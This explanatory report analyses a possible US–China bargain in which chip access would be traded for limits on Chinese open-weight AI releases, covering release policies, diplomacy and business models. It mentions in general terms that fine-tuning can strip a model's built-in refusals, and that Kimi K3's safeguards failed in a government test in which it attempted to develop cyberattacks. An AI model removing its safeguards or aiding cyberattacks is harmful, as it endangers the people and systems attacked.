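# Chinese open-weight AI releases as a bargaining item between the United States and China

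## What are open-weight models, and what would be exchanged for what?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese companies publish the strongest models of this kind, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best models and keep the weights private. The United States has restricted China's supply of the advanced chips used to train and run AI models. One possible bargain is therefore that China would hold back some of its releases and the United States would let China have more computing power. No public record shows either government formally proposing this.

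### What a developer gives away

A language model, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT, is a long list of numbers and a recipe for combining them. To produce text, a computer converts the user's words into numbers, combines them with the model's numbers to work out a likely next word, and repeats the process for each word after that. The developer trains the model by running it on vast amounts of text, measuring the error in each prediction, and adjusting the model's numbers slightly to reduce it. The final numbers are called the weights. Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

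*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford brief on the Chinese developers, describes a gradient of openness from models nobody outside the company can use to models anyone can download under a permissive licence. Hosted access lies in between. Users send requests to the developer's servers through a website, an app or a programming interface (API) and get answers back, but they don't receive the weights. Strictly, "open source" covers the training data and code as well as the weights. An August 2026 Nikkei Asia article, republished by KrASIA, noted that DeepSeek, Moonshot and the other Chinese developers in the current debate all withhold their training data. Chinese officials and newspapers nonetheless usually write "open source" when they mean open weights.

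A developer that hosts a model can screen requests and answers, close the accounts of abusive users, and alter or withdraw the model. It loses these controls over any copy that someone downloads. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, notes that the safeguards on DeepSeek's servers are not part of the weights that users download. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's safety policy of December 2026 therefore requires tests of open-weight candidates with those safeguards switched off.

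Other safeguards are built into the model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, which makes the refusals part of the weights. Anyone who holds the weights can change them by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Most fine-tuning serves ordinary purposes. The Chinese screen maker BOE built a factory model on top of Chinese open models, and a Singaporean programme adapted Alibaba's Qwen to the languages of Southeast Asia. But fine-tuning a model on examples in which it complies with harmful requests can gradually remove its refusals, for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. Built-in safeguards can also fail without being removed. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) cites a joint US and UK government analysis in which Kimi K3's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting to develop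 cyberattacks.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo, because a user must then supply the missing knowledge. Moonshot did this with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, cutting hacking data before it released the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

Some people also see benefits in the loss of control. Kyle Miller of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Nikkei Asia that security teams benefit from models they can run without guardrails and adapt to their own defences. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used a Chinese open model to analyse and contain an attack that came from OpenAI.

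Nobody can recall a published model, because copies sit on private machines in many countries and any holder can upload the file again. China's industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide, a figure repeated in People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), though the number of users must be far smaller. Jason Corso, an AI researcher at the University of Michigan, told Nikkei Asia that because removal is so difficult, Washington's most straightforward option would be to outlaw the use of Chinese models. In a bargain, China could therefore promise restraint only about models it has not yet published.

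Webster points out that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to work at full capacity, so in practice only companies, universities, governments and cloud providers can run them that way. A smaller model such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, which has about a hundredth as many parameters as Kimi K3, fits on a good workstation.

A model's abilities can spread even if its weights are never released. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which requires only hosted access to the stronger model. Trump administration officials accuse Moonshot and DeepSeek of distilling ChatGPT and Claude, against both services' terms of use. Distillation would work just as well on a Chinese model that stayed on its developer's servers, so withholding weights slows the spread of a model's abilities but doesn't stop it.

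### The Chinese developers and their models

DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, drew worldwide attention to Chinese open models in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. R1's ability and low cost shocked investors, and the US chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in US stock market history. By the end of 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that regularly published powerful models. One was the search company Baidu, which released its Ernie 4.5 series as open models in June 2025. Until then, its chief executive had been one of China's loudest advocates of closed models.

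Four developers matter most for a possible bargain. Three are startups with one flagship model line each: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM). The fourth is Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company whose Qwen models come in many sizes.

In August 2026 Webster gave the common Silicon Valley estimate that the leading open Chinese models trailed the leading US ones by roughly six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer than that when it was released. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it 55 on its index of general ability, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of OpenAI's and Google's flagship models that week, both at 53.

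Not all of these companies publish the weights of every model. Alibaba has changed course three times in 2026. It kept the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model behind its API, published its largest models again with Qwen 3.8, and then launched its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November for hosted access only (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). It still releases the weights of smaller Qwen4 models. DeepSeek has continued to release its weights so far. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), part of a regular survey of new open models, included its V4.1 Flash in October. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro shortly after the hosted launch (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*).

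| Date | Developer | Model | What outsiders can get | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 | Weights | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| By July 2026 | Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | Weights | KrASIA |
| July 2026 | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | Weights | Xinhua |
| August 2026 | DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Weights | KrASIA |
| August 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen 3.8-27B | Weights | KrASIA |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | Weights | Brand and Lambert |
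| November 2026 | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Weights, after a hosted launch in October | TechNode |
| November 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | Hosted access only | Stan |
| December 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Weights | TechNode |

### Why chips set the limit

Compute is the processing power used to train and run models, and it comes mainly from specialised chips. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability in the world, takes many thousands of these chips weeks or months, because each adjustment of the weights requires an enormous number of multiplications. Running a model also takes compute, because every word it generates requires another pass through the model, so demand grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks. A chip that is serving users cannot train the next model at the same time. A country's stock of chips therefore sets a joint limit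 on how many large models its companies can train and how many people they can serve.

Better engineering raises the cap but does not remove it, since a company with more chips can use the same techniques. Many Chinese developers use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model runs for each request. Moonshot reported that its changes for Kimi K3 raised computing efficiency by 250 percent.

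In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machinery for making them. It has revised these controls repeatedly since, and enforcement is imperfect. In July 2026 the Trump administration said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips in violation of the controls. Chinese firms are also moving work onto domestic hardware. *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？* (崔, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, reported that DeepSeek now serves V4.1 Flash at scale on Huawei's Ascend chips. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the CCID institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that shifting such work to Chinese chips could free high-end ones for developing the next frontier models. Likewise, even if Washington allowed chip exports only for serving customers, the imported chips could free others for training.

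The chip shortage also helps explain why Chinese startups publish weights. Webster notes that limited access to chips makes it hard for them to meet demand from users while training their next models. When a startup publishes a model, other companies run it on their own machines, so it reaches far more people than the startup could serve. Alibaba has a large cloud business and needs this help less, and Webster thinks it most likely kept the top Qwen 3.6 model closed for commercial reasons. If that is right, more chips might lead some startups to publish less, even without a promise to do so.

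### The exchange, and three kinds of restraint

In the simplest version of the trade, China would ensure that the weights of some models stayed private or were released later. In exchange, the United States would relax some of its limits on compute, for instance by licensing more chip exports or letting Chinese firms rent more chips in data centres abroad. China's side of the trade, release restraint, could take three forms, all of which Chinese companies already practise for their own reasons.

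The simplest option is not to release a model's weights. Alibaba, for example, charges developers anywhere $1.50 per million input tokens (word fragments) to use Qwen4-Max, but does not let them download it. Alibaba can therefore keep its filters in place and cut off users, and outsiders cannot fine-tune the model to remove its refusals.

Under delayed release, the developer still publishes the weights, but later. Moonshot AI opened hosted access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November, twelve days later. A delay that short makes little difference to security. With a six-month delay on top of the six-month lag in Webster's estimate, an ability would reach the public as open weights about a year after the first US model had it. Software makers could use the delay to find and fix flaws that the model would expose. After the delay,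 though, the weights would be as freely available as any other open weights.

Under release after testing, a developer decides whether to publish a model's weights based on the result of an evaluation. DeepSeek's December policy is the most detailed Chinese example. The company compares each model with others already in use in four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. A model weaker than the best existing open-weight model can be released after routine checks. One that equals or beats that model needs further risk analysis and approval from an internal ethics committee. If the model matches the global frontier in any of the areas, DeepSeek will not publish the weights unless documented analysis shows a sufficient margin below its red lines, the levels of risk it regards as unacceptable. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an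 article from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), reported that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the following day.

How much a testing rule restrains a developer depends on where the threshold is and who sets it. DeepSeek's thresholds shift whenever any developer publishes a stronger open model. The lowest tier then includes more capable models, which DeepSeek may release after only routine checks. An agreement between governments could instead fix the thresholds at a stated level of ability, but the two sides would first have to agree on how to measure ability.

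None of the three forms of restraint would stop China from building or using a model. Alibaba's unpublished Qwen4-Max, for example, has 2.4 trillion parameters, as many as its openly published predecessor, and runs in the company's office, coding and chat products. The Chinese government and armed forces could use an unpublished model as readily as a published one, and a developer could still share the weights privately with chosen partners. Restraint would limit access for foreign companies and researchers, other governments, and criminals. Extra compute would let Chinese companies train larger models and serve more users. The United States would therefore be increasing China's capacity to make models in exchange for a narrower spread of those models.

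## Has either government proposed such a trade?

Neither government has publicly proposed exchanging chips for limits on open-weight releases. American and Chinese officials have discussed AI at several meetings since 2024, often alongside disputes over chips, but the main public accounts do not mention open-weight models. The closest either side has come is a remark by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in May 2026 about keeping AI models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists.

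Public accounts of summits are better evidence of what governments agreed than of what they discussed, so either government could have proposed such a trade privately.

### From Geneva to the Beijing summit

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander's Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into political and trade concerns. MacCarthy and Schonander don't say which trade concerns, but the obvious candidate is the US chip controls, which were then 19 months old.

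In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments never scheduled a second round of formal AI talks after Donald Trump took office in January 2025, according to *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis by three researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai.

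MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of the talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws. The company decided not to release Mythos to the public and set up a programme to help participants protect their systems. The programme has since grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None of them was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. China therefore had its own reason to want talks, since its banks and power companies faced the same kind of attack without the programme's help.

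Trump and Xi met in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. During the visit, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". On 19 May, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The ministry did not mention a protocol in the remarks that the Fudan researchers quote.

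Because anyone can download an open-weight model, a government that wanted to keep one from non-state actors would have to stop or delay its release. Bessent did not draw that conclusion in public, and he gave no sign that he expected to offer China anything in return for its cooperation. He said that the United States could hold the talks because "we are in the lead", and that China was interested in guardrails because of that lead.

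US officials gave conflicting accounts of whether chips came up in Beijing. The Fudan researchers quote US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as telling Bloomberg TV that export controls were "not a major topic of discussion". Stan (2026) later reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Greer had denied any discussion of them. Trump first told reporters that the subject "didn't come up", then that it "did come up" and that "something could happen on that". Around the same time, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful but second-tier AI chip. None of these accounts connects the approvals with a Chinese promise about AI models.

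### The September state visit

In *US-China AI rivalry, part 1*, a July preview for the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, Li (2026) expected the September talks to cover "open-source risks" as well as frontier models and intellectual property theft. Open-source risks do not appear in the main accounts of what followed.

The AI talks took place during a trade negotiation. Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and Greer in New York on 20 September for economic talks, and the two teams also discussed AI there, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the US side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

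Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and will hold the next exchange by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. They also agreed to open a communication channel for incidents. The fact sheet does not define an incident, so it is unclear whether a cyberattack carried out with a downloaded Chinese model would count. Even if it did, a warning would come after the weights were public.

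At the same meetings, the two governments agreed on recommendations for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and kept working on US complaints about shortages of rare earths, metals whose supply China dominates. Neither government publicly attached a similar exchange of concessions to the AI items.

Both sides also described the dialogue in ways that don't fit well with a deal on releases. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead. *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), the account by China's state news agency Xinhua (新华社), quotes Xi as telling Trump that each country should develop its own strengths instead of guarding against the other. Xi also proposed working together to prevent the misuse of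 AI. In that account, he doesn't mention chips or open models, though "guarding against the other" could well refer to export controls.

### The November exchange and the Shenzhen meeting

The Chinese side expected the November exchange to turn to specifics. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* is a post by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to Chinese state television. It cites someone involved in the negotiations, who said the two sides would discuss three topics: how to classify and grade AI risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to bring AI governance into wider exchanges in which China and other countries had a full say. The list does not include chips or open models, but a shared definition of a serious risk would be a first step towards any rule about which weights a company may publish.

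Bessent set out the US agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This comes closer to release restraint than anything in the September agreement, since testing a model before release is useful mainly if a bad result can delay or prevent the release. But Bessent did not propose that either government act on the test results.

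On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. This makes it less likely that Washington was planning to offer compute at the summit, although negotiators sometimes add restrictions so that they can later offer to lift them.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump named super intelligence as one area for more cooperation, and the two agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.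 George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls.

The next day, Bessent described a more specific result: Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account has only the general language about human control. Bessent also said that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy and that Washington had curtailed remote access to better ones. He called Chinese AI models "dangerous", said that attackers were using them, and argued that the best defence was for US laboratories to keep their lead.

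The outcome of the exchange promised for November is unclear. Yonhap had taken the date to mean the leaders' meeting, and Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may not have planned a separate session of experts. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an essay by Gilad Abiri on the Chinese news site Caixin (财新网), still described the next dialogue as set for that month. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's interview mentions any result from talks on testing. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

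### The Brookings case against the trade

MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in July 2026 that the United States should not even contemplate giving China more powerful chips in return for constraints on its open models. Their raising the idea suggests that people in Washington were already discussing it.

Their main reason is that they don't want the AI dialogue to be a negotiation. They want technical experts to meet regularly and share what they know about testing models and reducing risks, without either government making concessions in exchange for others. They think the governments trust each other too little to do more. Release restrictions might enter the dialogue eventually, after the two sides have gradually built confidence. They cite Geneva as a warning against letting politics and trade intrude.

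Geneva is weak evidence for this, because it was a single meeting and the two leaders agreed on a joint position on nuclear weapons six months later. The September 2026 talks also mixed AI with trade, which MacCarthy and Schonander had warned against. Economic officials led both delegations, and AI shared the agenda with tariffs. The talks still led to a dialogue and an incident channel within a week, though neither side gave up anything it valued. They show that the two countries can cooperate modestly on AI while discussing trade, but an exchange that required each side to give up something it valued would be a much harder test.

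The point about trust is stronger, because the United States cannot take chips back after delivery and China cannot recall a model after publication. A government that broke its promise could therefore keep much of what it had already gained.

MacCarthy and Schonander also expect Beijing to take offence. Chinese companies publish models to embed their technology at home and abroad, so Beijing would see pressure against open releases as an attempt to hold back its AI industry, using safety as a pretext. This is a good objection to a demand that offers nothing in return, but a weaker one to a trade, which Beijing could refuse if it was offered too little. The objection also depends on their observation that almost all of China's models were open. Since then, Alibaba has launched Qwen4-Max without weights, and DeepSeek has written conditions for publishing its strongest models. China would now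 give up less by limiting only its most capable models than it would have in July, but the United States would also gain less.

US policy on open models is another obstacle to a trade. Washington does not restrict American open-weight models, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 praised their "geostrategic value". China could fairly ask why it should give up something the United States encourages at home. One answer would be a shared capability threshold, so that developers in both countries face the same rule once their models exceed a measured level of ability. But Washington would then have to bind its own companies too, and Trump's reluctance about guardrails makes that unlikely.

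However, on 12 June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards against dangerous requests. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but kept Mythos 5 limited to approved US users. Washington therefore already accepts that some models are too dangerous to spread freely, but it has no comparable power over Chinese releases. If a Chinese company published the weights of an equally capable model, the restriction on Mythos would protect very little.

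Finally, MacCarthy and Schonander argue that export controls belong in a separate forum. Many members of Congress want tighter controls but could still support safety talks if the talks don't put those controls at risk. This argument is mostly about US politics, and it is persuasive. In May the Fudan researchers described a House bill to align US and allied controls on chipmaking equipment, and quoted Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. A safety dialogue that could end in chip sales would attract more opposition than one limited to exchanging testing methods.

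They would still let the experts work together on the engineering problem of keeping an open model's safeguards in place after users modify it. If that research succeeded, there would be less need for restraint in releasing open models.

### Safety talks with chips kept out

MacCarthy and Schonander quote three other Americans who have argued for AI talks with China. The three differ on how much they want from the talks, but none of the quoted positions includes selling chips in return for restraint.

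Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, proposes the most ambitious limits. He wants AI safety agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and would put "modest constraints" on US capabilities. He also wants the United States to tighten export controls to keep the largest possible lead, and he would leave those controls out of the safety talks. Each side would accept limits in return for the other's limits. It is hard to see why Beijing would accept new constraints from a rival that was also cutting its supply of chips, unless the shared danger or the US limits mattered a great deal to it.

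Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposes a crisis-management mechanism in which the two governments would define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biological security, military escalation by autonomous systems, the theft of models, and use by non-state actors. The red line on non-state actors would affect open-weight models if the governments took it seriously. MacCarthy and Schonander think even this mechanism is too much for the next phase. The September incident channel provides a small part of what Triolo proposes, since it lets the governments warn each other but sets no agreed red lines.

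Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, favours "parallel" discussion and action. Each government would take the precautions it considers wise and tell the other about them. Neither would test its models or restrain their development only because the other did so or made a concession. MacCarthy and Schonander adopt this idea and cite the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a model. Each country wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons, so they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI, as Bessent describes it, has the same form.

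Parallel action has advantages for open models. Neither government has to decide what a concession is worth or catch the other cheating, and a Chinese company that withholds a dangerous model doesn't appear to be giving in to Washington. But parallel action gives China no new reason to hold back, so it can only produce restraint that China already wants. Nuclear command was an easy case because neither government gains by handing a launch decision to a machine. China does gain from open releases, so there will probably be models that Washington would like withheld and Beijing would prefer to publish.

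### The case for linking chips to open models

The strongest argument for the trade starts from Bessent's aim. Washington can make US companies guard their models better, but only Beijing can restrict which weights Chinese companies publish. If the best open models stay some months behind the frontier, criminals will get each dangerous ability after that delay, however well US companies protect their servers.

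Beijing also has some interest in restraint, because a criminal can use an open model against a Chinese bank as easily as against an American one. The Fudan researchers describe preventing attacks by terrorists and criminal networks as a common national security interest. But Chinese developers would give up the most, because they publish the strongest open models. The United States would need to offer something valuable in return, and the obvious candidate is compute, which China is short of and Washington largely controls. Extra chips would also ease the shortage that leads some startups to publish weights.

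Bessent handles both trade and AI for the United States, and He Lifeng led the Chinese team at the September talks that covered both subjects, so they could discuss a combined package without creating a new forum.

A milder trade than a ban would let Chinese companies publish most models, while Beijing would vet the strongest ones before release and ask for chips in return. This would build on the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described in November. Abiri argues that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, because an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong, but he does not suggest offering chips in return. The value of vetting to Washington would depend on whether Beijing withheld the models that failed.

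Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen contain the main US objection to such a trade. He agrees that Chinese models are dangerous, but his remedy is for American laboratories to stay ahead, and more chips for China would make that harder. A lead offers some protection, because defenders with a better model can find and repair software flaws before a weaker model reaches attackers. But the repairs help only where they are installed, and many hospitals, small companies and local governments are slow to install them. A lead also protects less against biological weapons, for which there is often no quick repair. The more weight one gives these cases, the more valuable a limit on releases becomes relative to the lead.

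Making concessions to keep models private could also give Chinese developers and officials a reason to threaten more releases than they had planned. The United States has so far preferred measures that it can take alone. Global Times reported in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) that Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems shortly before a November internet conference in Wuzhen. The order may protect the agencies' data, but it doesn't stop others from downloading the weights.

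### How Chinese writers treat the link

Chinese commentators often link chips to AI cooperation, but usually to complain about US policy. *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily (中国日报), accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while limiting high-tech exports to China. The Fudan researchers called chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. On this view, Washington should relax the controls to show good faith, not in exchange for a Chinese concession.

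The Fudan analysis also argues that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" of chip sales in place of fair market access, or to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies that it considers unreliable. The conditions under discussion were a US share of the sales revenue and testing of the chips on US soil. A condition on which models Chinese companies may publish would go further, because it would give Washington influence over those companies' own products.

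Open models have taken on political meaning as a response to US chip controls. *美国收紧对华AI芯片限制，中国为何反而打开技术大门？* (2026), a commentary in the nationalist newspaper Global Times (环球时报), contrasted tighter US chip limits with China's decision to open its technology. If openness is partly a response to the controls, Beijing might in principle scale it back when they ease. But Beijing has praised openness as a virtue, so trading it away would be awkward. Beijing has also shown little interest in restraint in general, and Stan reported in September that it had dismissed the AI industry's own proposal for a slowdown as fearmongering.

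The most developed Chinese proposal does not link open-model releases to chip access. 张 (2026), in *中美AI合作有何新空间*, a commentary for the business outlet Yicai, considers it unrealistic to ask either country to stop competing over advanced chips and frontier models. He suggests "red lines plus a cooperation list". Both countries would keep strict limits on military AI, advanced chip design and the means of attacking critical infrastructure, and would cooperate more on safety, technical standards and basic science. He mentions open models mainly to argue that technology blockades fail, since people can download the models anywhere. He does not propose that China restrict them, with or without chips in return.

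## What do open releases earn China in money and influence?

Chinese developers charge most users nothing for their published weights. They profit indirectly, because the weights attract attention, investors and customers for paid services. The releases also give China influence, since companies and governments abroad build on Chinese models. Startups such as Moonshot would lose the most if the releases stopped. Alibaba would lose less, because it can serve customers from its own cloud, and it already keeps its best model private.

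### How a free model makes money

Open releases can help a new company get noticed. Moonshot's original Kimi model was closed, and it attracted so little interest that the company published the weights of later generations, according to the technology blog Interconnected. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers found that these later models were cheap and good at coding. In July 2026, Kimi K3 put the company on the front page of the New York Times. The later models were also better than the first, so openness was not the only reason for the attention.

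Attention then helps a company recruit and raise money. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on China's economy and security, gives the example of MiniMax, a Shanghai startup with widely downloaded models. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its share price doubled on the first day. Moonshot's value has risen faster, from just over $4 billion in December 2025, according to Telecomlive's *China’s Moonshot AI seeks $30 billion value in new funding talks*. By September 2026 it was raising money at a valuation of $50 billion, and DeepSeek was valued at about $74 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). These prices reflect investors' hopes for future profits, and a ban on publishing weights would change those hopes before it changed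 any revenue.

Most of the income comes from hosted access. Moonshot sells subscriptions to its Kimi app and charges developers to use its API. Its annual recurring revenue, which projects current subscription and usage income over a full year, rose from $200 million in April 2026 to $300 million in June, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). DoNews' *月之暗面Kimi K3驱动年收冲刺20亿美元* (2026) puts the August figure at $1 billion. This machine-written brief is a weak source, but its figure is consistent with a report, cited in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), that Moonshot's API revenue had tripled since K3 came out. Moonshot wants to pass $2 billion by the end of the year, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in posttoday's *จีนผงาด! Moonshot AI ตั้งเป้าโกยรายได้ 2 พันล้านเหรียญภายในสิ้นปี* (2026).

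Moonshot opened hosted access to K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Three days after opening access, it had to stop accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. The first rush of customers was therefore paying for hosted access to a very good model that nobody could yet download, although Moonshot's promise to release the weights probably added to the publicity.

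Alibaba earns money from its open models by renting out computers through its cloud business. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has argued that developers who run small Qwen models on their own machines also need rented computers once they build real products, the newsletter AI Central reported in April 2026. The free models thus bring customers to Alibaba's cloud. In the third quarter of 2026, the cloud business took in 61 billion yuan (about $9.1 billion), 53 percent more than a year earlier, and made an adjusted profit of 8.8 billion yuan, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). The unit that builds the Qwen models and apps took in only 4.4 billion yuan and lost 10.5 billion. Alibaba can afford to give models away because of its cloud profits, but a startup without a cloud business can't recover its costs that way.

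### Charging the companies that host the model

Under the usual open licences, any cloud company can download a model and sell access to it without paying the developer. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page restricts this. Most people can still use, modify and resell the model for free, but a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have revenue of more than $20 million over twelve months. Companies of any size that run K3 only for their own staff owe nothing. Very large products built on the model must display its name.

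The licence doesn't state a fee. Moonshot was seeking up to 30 percent of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3 services, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. Moonshot's talks with the three companies were at an early stage in late August, and they had not settled the split, access to data, or how to audit the amount of text the model processed, which determines the bill. Some smaller cloud companies had already signed.

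Charging large hosts is a good way to collect money because few customers can run a model of this size themselves. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which is slightly smaller than K3, needs 48 Nvidia H200 chips at full precision, or 16 when heavily compressed, according to vLLM's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*. Even companies licensed to run the model for free will often pay a host instead. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison (2026) found seven companies selling access to it through one marketplace, most of them at the same price. Hosts of free models usually undercut one another, so the matching prices may mean that these hosts owed Moonshot a share, though one day of prices is weak evidence.

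Alibaba put a similar clause in the licence for Qwen3.8-Max, with a threshold of $50 million. The clause also covers companies that sell AI work assistants, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B has no such clause. Alibaba also kept some features for paying customers. Only the hosted version accepts images, according to Qwen's page for the downloadable model.

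DeepSeek still licenses its models royalty-free and irrevocably, the trade site Forkast reported, so it earns no direct income when an American cloud sells them. Hosts can use them for free instead of K3, and this limits what Moonshot can charge for K3.

Fees also make a developer easier for Washington to regulate, or as Interconnected puts it, "With revenue comes regulability." A cloud company can download Moonshot's files without dealing with Moonshot, but sharing revenue requires a contract, which US sanctions could forbid.

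### Alibaba's changes of course as a test

Alibaba has switched between open and closed flagships within a single year, which gives a rough test of whether openness pays. From 2023 it published many Qwen models but offered its top series, Max, only through an API, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*. In spring 2026 it withheld not only the strongest Qwen 3.6 model but also the second-tier Qwen3.6-Plus, and began charging for its coding tool, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. Alibaba said it would keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes" and reserve the most capable ones for paid access.

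On 12 August Alibaba reversed course and published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* presents the release as Alibaba's response to Kimi K3, whose weights had come out 16 days earlier. In November Alibaba reversed course again and did not publish the weights of Qwen4-Max.

Alibaba's sales don't follow its switches between open and closed flagship models. Revenue from its AI products has more than doubled year on year in each of the last thirteen quarters, including the months when every flagship was closed. Growth in its cloud business overall did rise from 45 percent in the second quarter, when the flagships were closed, to 53 percent in the third, when Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max halfway through. The release may have contributed, but Alibaba credited demand from AI laboratories and from industries such as cars, finance and biotechnology.

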